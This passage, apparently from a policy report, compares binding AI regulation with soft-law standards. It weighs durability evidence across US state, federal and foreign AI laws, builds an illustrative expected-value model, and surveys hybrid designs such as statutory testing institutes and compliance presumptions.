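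Frontier AI laws went through a similar filter before they passed. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. California's earlier, vetoed bill included a "kill switch" provision, a duty to be able to shut a model down, which CSIS did not find in the newer state bills it examined. Anyone who studies only the enacted laws will miss the demanding provisions that failed. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has warned of a related problem in research on policy feedback, where researchers have tended to choose cases in which feedback occurred.

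Weakness does not explain every case. The federal guidance on hiring software was not binding, but the Trump administration withdrew it within days of taking office. The chip thresholds have cost Nvidia sales in China but are still in force. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from their bill, although CSIS describes such protections as cheap and effective.

To tell whether artifacts last because they demand little, we would need to compare duties that are equally demanding but differ in legal form, or that share a form but differ in how much they demand. Illinois may provide the second kind of comparison. In 2026 its legislators passed SB 315, a frontier AI bill that resembles California's law but requires large developers to undergo outside audits, whereas California requires them only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. If both laws are in force and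 the same companies attack them, the loss of the Illinois audits alone would suggest that California's law lasts because it is mild. If the audits survived too, mildness would be a less convincing explanation. A federal law that overrode both state laws would prevent this comparison.

Researchers could run a broader test by listing every provision of the current AI laws and asking engineers and lawyers how much each would change a company's conduct. They could then follow the provisions through the next change of government and compare provisions that had similar ratings with each other. The ratings have to come first, because people who know that a provision survived may remember it as mild.

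### How many independent cases are there?

The table has 16 rows but far fewer independent cases. Twelve rows concern federal artifacts whose fate after January 2025 depended on one administration, which also pressured California and Colorado. South Korea's change of president and the 2024 European election add two more political changes, and a few of the older American artifacts also went through the handovers of 2017 or 2021. The table therefore covers at most five political changes, and the AI-specific artifacts faced only some of them.

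The jurisdictions also influenced each other. CSIS attributes much of the similarity between frontier AI rules to the same experts, companies and campaign groups, some of which had the same funders. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then led a working group on the EU's code of practice. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of another group on that code and co-wrote the policy report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. So when these places adopt similar rules, they are not judging them independently.

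The causes also overlap. The statutory definition and the inventory are hard to repeal, had support from both parties and have other texts relying on them, so their survival cannot show which of those features mattered. With at most five political changes and seven overlapping causes, the cases can show that a particular cause is not enough to save an artifact, but not how much each cause contributes.

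## Are standards and vocabulary a better investment than binding rules?

People who want governments to make AI safer have limited money, staff and political goodwill. The revocation of Biden's 2023 AI order gives them a reason not to put all of these into binding rules that the next government may repeal. Legal scholars call the main alternative "soft law": standards, codes, guidelines and other documents that set expectations no government can directly enforce. Soft law may last longer, but it probably changes companies' conduct less in any given year. The better investment depends on how much less, how likely a binding rule is to pass, and how soon dangerous AI arrives.

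### The case for soft law

The law professor Gary Marchant has argued for years that soft law suits AI better than regulation does. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) explains that AI crosses too many industries and agencies for one comprehensive law and changes too fast for regulators to keep up. A standards body can revise a document without a formal rulemaking, several bodies can try different approaches at once, and a standard can apply in many countries. He concedes that careful firms will comply while careless ones won't, and that companies may use soft law for "whitewashing". In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he borrows Churchill's line about democracy, calling soft law perhaps the worst form of governance except for all the others.

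Marchant's answer to weak enforcement is to rely on more than regulators. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that has no risk-management programme, and research funders can attach a code of conduct to their grants. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against false promises. If a developer advertises that it follows a code requiring outside tests before every release, then skips the tests, the commission could treat the broken promise as a deceptive practice, even though no law requires the tests. But a company can avoid this risk by promising less.

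Marchant also argues that soft law gives later regulators experience to draw on and sometimes "hardens" into regulation. His example, a California resolution supporting a set of AI principles, is weak because the resolution required nothing. The EU is a better example. In 2018 the European Commission chose to write guidelines instead of proposing a law. Three years later it proposed the AI Act, whose preamble refers to those guidelines. Marchant had expected no comprehensive regulation for some time unless a disaster provoked it. That forecast proved wrong in the EU within about five years, but it has held for US federal law for nearly eight.

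In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then a researcher affiliated with Oxford University, made a similar case for international technical standards. Cihon pointed out that trade rules, like laws and contracts, can spread a voluntary standard. The World Trade Organization tells its members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

Cihon sees early agreement on definitions and measurements as a first step towards enforceable agreements. The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave countries a framework for protecting the ozone layer, and two years later the Montreal Protocol bound them to phase out the chemicals that damage it. Shared vocabulary could help AI legislation in the same way. CSIS notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have been significant obstacles to passing laws. An agreed definition would remove one obstacle,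 but legislators would still disagree about who should bear the costs.

Cihon acknowledges that standards have limits. By 2017 organisations held more than 360,000 certificates for the environmental standard ISO 14001, and certifying one facility could cost over $100,000, yet the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems. He also finds that market forces give companies too little reason to adopt standards for basic research, which is far removed from any sale. This gap is serious for AI because a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally before any customer sees it.

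*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of standards. Mueller and Yoo argue that people should compare standards with regulation as it actually works, including its delays and shortage of expertise, rather than with an ideal version. They accept that companies have more reason to adopt standards that make products work together than standards that only cost money, such as those on algorithmic bias. They think firms adopt the costly ones largely because they fear that government will otherwise impose something harsher, and they cite a 2000 study of corporate environmentalism by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett in support.

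Under this argument, strong standards depend on a believable threat of binding rules. Mueller and Yoo count the low administrative cost of standards as an advantage when the Trump administration is hostile to regulatory agencies. But the same hostility makes the threat less believable. A standard may therefore survive a deregulating government but have less effect while that government is in office.

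### The case for enforceable duties

Developers in a race have a reason to skip expensive safety measures even if they would all prefer a safer industry. Suppose two companies each find that fixing a flaw would delay a new model by three months. Either would accept the delay if the other did too, but a company that waits alone loses customers. A voluntary standard can specify what to fix, but a binding rule can also give each company assurance that its rival has to wait.

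Anthropic's safety policy shows how this pressure works. In 2023 the company indicated that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, arguing that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Semafor quotes an executive telling *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Some of the stronger measures became recommendations for the whole industry, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had a separate section for them.

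The Anthropic case is not clear-cut. The company kept its existing safeguards, and its old policy had already allowed it to relax them if competitors did less. Williams and Freund think it was better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honour. A company policy is also easier to rewrite than an international standard, which no single firm controls. But a firm can stop following a voluntary standard whenever it likes, so the incentive to defect is much the same. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a separate document, and it cannot set those obligations aside because a rival has pulled ahead.

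Evidence from other companies supports this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI laboratories write their own commitments, judge their own compliance and revise the commitments alone. When one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score 16 companies on the promises they made to Biden's White House. On average they earned about half the available marks, and 11 earned none for protecting their models' weights. The scores for protecting weights may be too harsh, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security.

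Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues for binding rules. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, so Anthropic supported laws that required developers to publish information. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify going further. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

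Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since large developers can more easily afford expensive tests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. But even Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, so the argument from competition does not depend on trusting Amodei.

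The answer depends on whether governments enforce the binding rules. The AI Diffusion Rule was binding, but the US government never enforced it, and South Korea has put the fines in its AI law on hold. Companies that expect no penalty face the same competitive pressure as they did before the rule.

### The case for combining them

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that legislators struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, while industry standards leave decisions about values to people whom voters cannot remove. They propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one.

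For example, a legislature could limit how much help with biological weapons an AI model may give. Licensed regulators would then compete to design tests for whether models stay within that limit, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from regulators that let dangerous models through. Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme works only if officials can recognise poor testing.

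Standards can also prepare people to enforce later laws, though this preparation may have little effect if no law follows. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) describes guidance in the Gulf states as "proto-statutes" that show companies what to expect and help train the lawyers, auditors and engineers future regulators will need. It also finds that many ethics codes there call for transparency without specifying how to audit it.

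A law can also help companies choose among standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a review of more than 600 soft-law programmes for AI and a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards. A small company cannot read them all, but a law that names two or three gives it a place to start. Laws can in turn depend on standards. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the standards were late.

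Soft law can also weaken hard law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, studied international agreements and concluded that the two work best together when powerful states want the same thing. When states disagree about how to divide the benefits and burdens, they may promote soft law to undermine a binding agreement they dislike. The United States and the EU used rival rules this way in their dispute over genetically modified food. If the same holds within the United States, a standard on cyberattacks should lead to legislation more easily than a standard on bias, because the parties agree more about cyberattacks.

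### A model of the choice

In a simple expected-value model, the choice depends on how much safety each option provides a year and how likely it is to survive a change of government. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a binding rule provides 10 units of safety a year and has a 0.4 chance of surviving each transition, with transitions every four years. A standard provides 2 units a year but has a 0.9 chance of surviving each transition. Both start at the beginning of a term, and neither returns once it has ended.

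If an artifact provides *v* units a year and survives each transition with probability *s*, its expected value over *n* terms is:

4*v* × (1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ⁿ⁻¹)

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 40 | 8 |
| Second term | 16 | 7.2 |
| Third term | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| **Total over three terms** | **62.4** | **21.7** |
| Total with no time limit | 66.7 | 80 |
| Chance of adoption | 0.3 | 0.9 |
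| **Three-term total × chance of adoption** | **18.7** | **19.5** |
| Unlimited total × chance of adoption | 20 | 72 |

Over three terms, the rule is worth nearly three times as much as the standard, although it probably lasts only one term. With no time limit, the standard is worth more, with a total of 80 (8 ÷ 0.1) against about 67 (40 ÷ 0.6) for the rule. But the standard's running total takes 68 years to catch up, which would be in the 2090s, so few people planning AI policy should give its eventual lead much weight.

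The chance of adoption matters much sooner. If the rule has a 0.3 chance of passing and the standard a 0.9 chance, the standard comes out slightly ahead over three terms, but raising the rule's chance to 0.32 would put the rule ahead. With these yields and survival rates, the standard comes out ahead over three terms only if it is at least 2.9 times as likely to be adopted as the rule.

The chance of a strong federal rule is hard to judge. In late November 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that Democrats could pass a bill after they take control of Congress in January. The White House might still resist it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have also had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

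A survival chance of 0.4 is reasonable for a contested rule but too low for an ordinary one. About 85% of past executive orders lasted through the next term even when the other party won the presidency. With a survival chance of 0.8, the rule would be worth 97.6 over three terms, or 29.3 after allowing for the chance of adoption. The model also assumes that a transition endangers the rule every four years, although voters often re-elect a president or choose a successor from the same party.

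The yields are the least certain figures because nobody has measured how much safety a year of either instrument provides. Halving the standard's yield would halve every total in its column. The standard is usually the better choice if standards change conduct half as much as rules do, but even a short-lived rule is better if they change almost nothing.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives the value of an adopted artifact, but an investor needs to know how much their own effort would add. Companies and standards bodies have reasons to write standards without outside help. Suppose a campaign would raise a standard's chance of adoption from 0.85 to 0.9, or a rule's from 0.2 to 0.3. Over three terms, the campaign would add 1.1 units for the standard or 6.2 for the rule. The rule is then the better investment, even though it probably won't be adopted. The standard could easily be the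 better investment in a technical field where nobody else would write it.

Companies may also keep the testing teams and software they built to comply with a rule after it is repealed. If those were then worth just one unit a year, the rule's three-term value would rise to 68.2, or 20.4 after adjusting for the chance of adoption, which is higher than the standard's value. Whether a company keeps a practice depends partly on what it costs to maintain. It has little reason to stop using a security tool that works, but it may well stop writing a report that is no longer required.

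Backlash, by contrast, reduces a rule's value. An unpopular rule can unite its opponents, give them an example to campaign against and make legislators wary of trying again. Colorado's Act gave federal officials such an example, even after its repeal. If backlash subtracted one unit a year after repeal, the rule's value would fall to 17.0, and the standard would be the better investment by a wider margin. But some standards provoke a backlash too, as the order to remove references to diversity and misinformation from NIST's framework shows.

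Opponents of regulation can also use a standard to block a stronger law. Mueller and Yoo expect companies to adopt strict standards partly to fend off government action, so a successful standard may prevent the rule. In January 2025, Fair Observer correctly predicted that supporters of "industry self-regulation" would offer it as an alternative to detailed mandates. If a standard reduced the chance of the rule in the model from 0.3 to 0.2, the loss would be 6.2 units, almost a third of the standard's own value.

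Cihon notes that, under trade law, a new international standard can also give one country grounds to challenge another's existing regulations. He presents this as a way to spread good standards, but a country could use it against a law that is stricter than the standard. The danger is limited for now because few such disputes have succeeded, trade rules make exceptions for urgent safety and national security problems, and scholars disagree about whether those rules cover purely digital products.

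The model also leaves out the benefit of having a text ready after an incident. Marchant expected a disaster to produce drastic and "poorly-matched" regulation because legislators would have to write it in a hurry. If experts had already agreed on definitions and tests, legislators could adopt those instead. Assume there is a 50% chance of a serious incident, and that a ready text would then raise the chance of a sound rule by 20 percentage points. Ignoring the delay, this adds 6.2 units, the same amount that the blocking effect subtracted.

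Ready-made texts have a mixed record. Williams and Freund say company safety frameworks were a foundation for the frontier AI laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. But after the Mythos release, the White House did not revive Biden's reporting requirements, although a draft regulation was available. A ready-made text is more useful when the people in power do not associate it with their opponents.

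### How forecasts of dangerous AI change the choice

The model weights every year equally, but most of the harm might come in a short period, when AI systems first become capable of causing a catastrophe. The protection in force during that period would then matter most. The next table gives the expected units a year in each term, using the same chances of adoption and survival.

| When dangerous AI arrives | Rule | Standard |
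|---|---|---|
| First term | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Second term | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Third term | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The rule is better only if the danger comes before the first transition. Someone who expects the danger in either the first or the third term should prefer the rule if they think the first is at least 45% likely. The switch comes earlier than in the three-term totals because protection in the first term doesn't help if the danger comes in the third.

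In 2019 Cihon cited predictions that AI would match people at most tasks within several decades, which left time for a standard to spread and lead to firmer agreements. Amodei, however, wrote in 2026 that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two. On that forecast, such systems would arrive before the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029, so a rule's chance of surviving the transition would hardly matter.

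If dangerous AI will arrive soon, a rule is also less likely to be ready in time. Amodei himself says that Congress can take several years to act. People who expect dangerous AI soon have reason to look for measures that officials can take under existing law, such as the letter that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. These can take effect within days, but they give companies and the public few of the safeguards that a legislature could provide. Standards are not a quick alternative either if experts have not written them yet.

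If forecasts put the risks decades away, legislators have time to learn which ones are real, though organised opposition may grow with the industry while they wait. But a technical requirement written decades early would probably describe the wrong systems, whereas a testing institute or a well-maintained standard could adapt.

### Designs that mix the two

Legislators can give different parts of a policy different legal forms, so that the parts likely to last support the parts that bind.

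| Design | What binds companies | How a hostile government could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A testing institute in statute | Nothing, unless another law requires tests | Cut its budget or leave senior posts empty |
| A standard named in law | A duty to follow it, or a legal benefit for doing so | Rewrite the standard, if its own agency controls the text |
| An adjustable threshold | The duties above the threshold | Raise the threshold until few companies are covered |
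| Licensed private regulators | A duty to hire one and pass its tests | License lenient ones |

An institute established by statute is the easiest of these for politicians to accept, since it requires nothing of companies. It is useful mainly because it keeps trained staff and working tests available until legislators want to use them. Amodei's plan would need experts in government whether officials tested the models or only supervised private testers, and recruiting them after an incident would waste months. An institute does little to change a race between companies until a law attaches consequences to its findings.

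Laws that name a standard can have very different effects depending on their wording. According to Fryc, Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk-management framework that takes outside standards into account. A bill in Washington State would presume that a company had complied with the law if it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A New York bill would require companies to follow NIST's framework or another standard chosen by the state's attorney general. The New York bill would therefore let the state name a replacement if a president had parts of NIST's framework removed.

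A presumption of compliance is useful only when there is a binding duty to meet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses this as a test, counting a voluntary code only if following it creates a formal presumption that a company has met a binding obligation already in force. A code written in anticipation of a future law does not qualify. The test excludes some codes that influence companies, but it is a good way to tell whether a legislature has given a code legal force.

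States can also reward compliance with standards by limiting lawsuits. *Private Standards as Liability Shields* proposes that states protect AI systems from liability if they meet recognised, comprehensive risk-management standards. It presents this as an option states have despite federal threats to override their laws and restrict their funding. But companies could help write an undemanding standard and then use it to escape liability. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, raises this concern about giving makers of self-driving cars full immunity for following standards they had influenced.

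Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would require more of developers in return for protection. According to Fryc, a developer would have to test and audit its system and send the state attorney general information about its training data, foreseeable risks and red-team results. A safer approach still would be to treat compliance only as evidence of reasonable care, as courts already do with other industry standards.

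Fixing a threshold in statute protects it from hostile officials but lets it become obsolete. If officials can change it, they can keep up with the technology or quietly exempt almost everyone. A statute could let the regulator lower the threshold on its own but require a legislative vote to raise it. However, as computing became cheaper, more and more ordinary models would come under the law, and a deadlocked legislature might not raise the threshold to exempt them.

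Federal and state law can also back each other up. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wants existing state AI rules to remain unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. This condition would prevent a weak federal law from replacing working state duties, but a later Congress could still repeal the federal law and leave nothing in its place. Congress could guard against this by providing that the displaced state laws take effect again if the federal duties are repealed, though a later Congress could remove that provision too.
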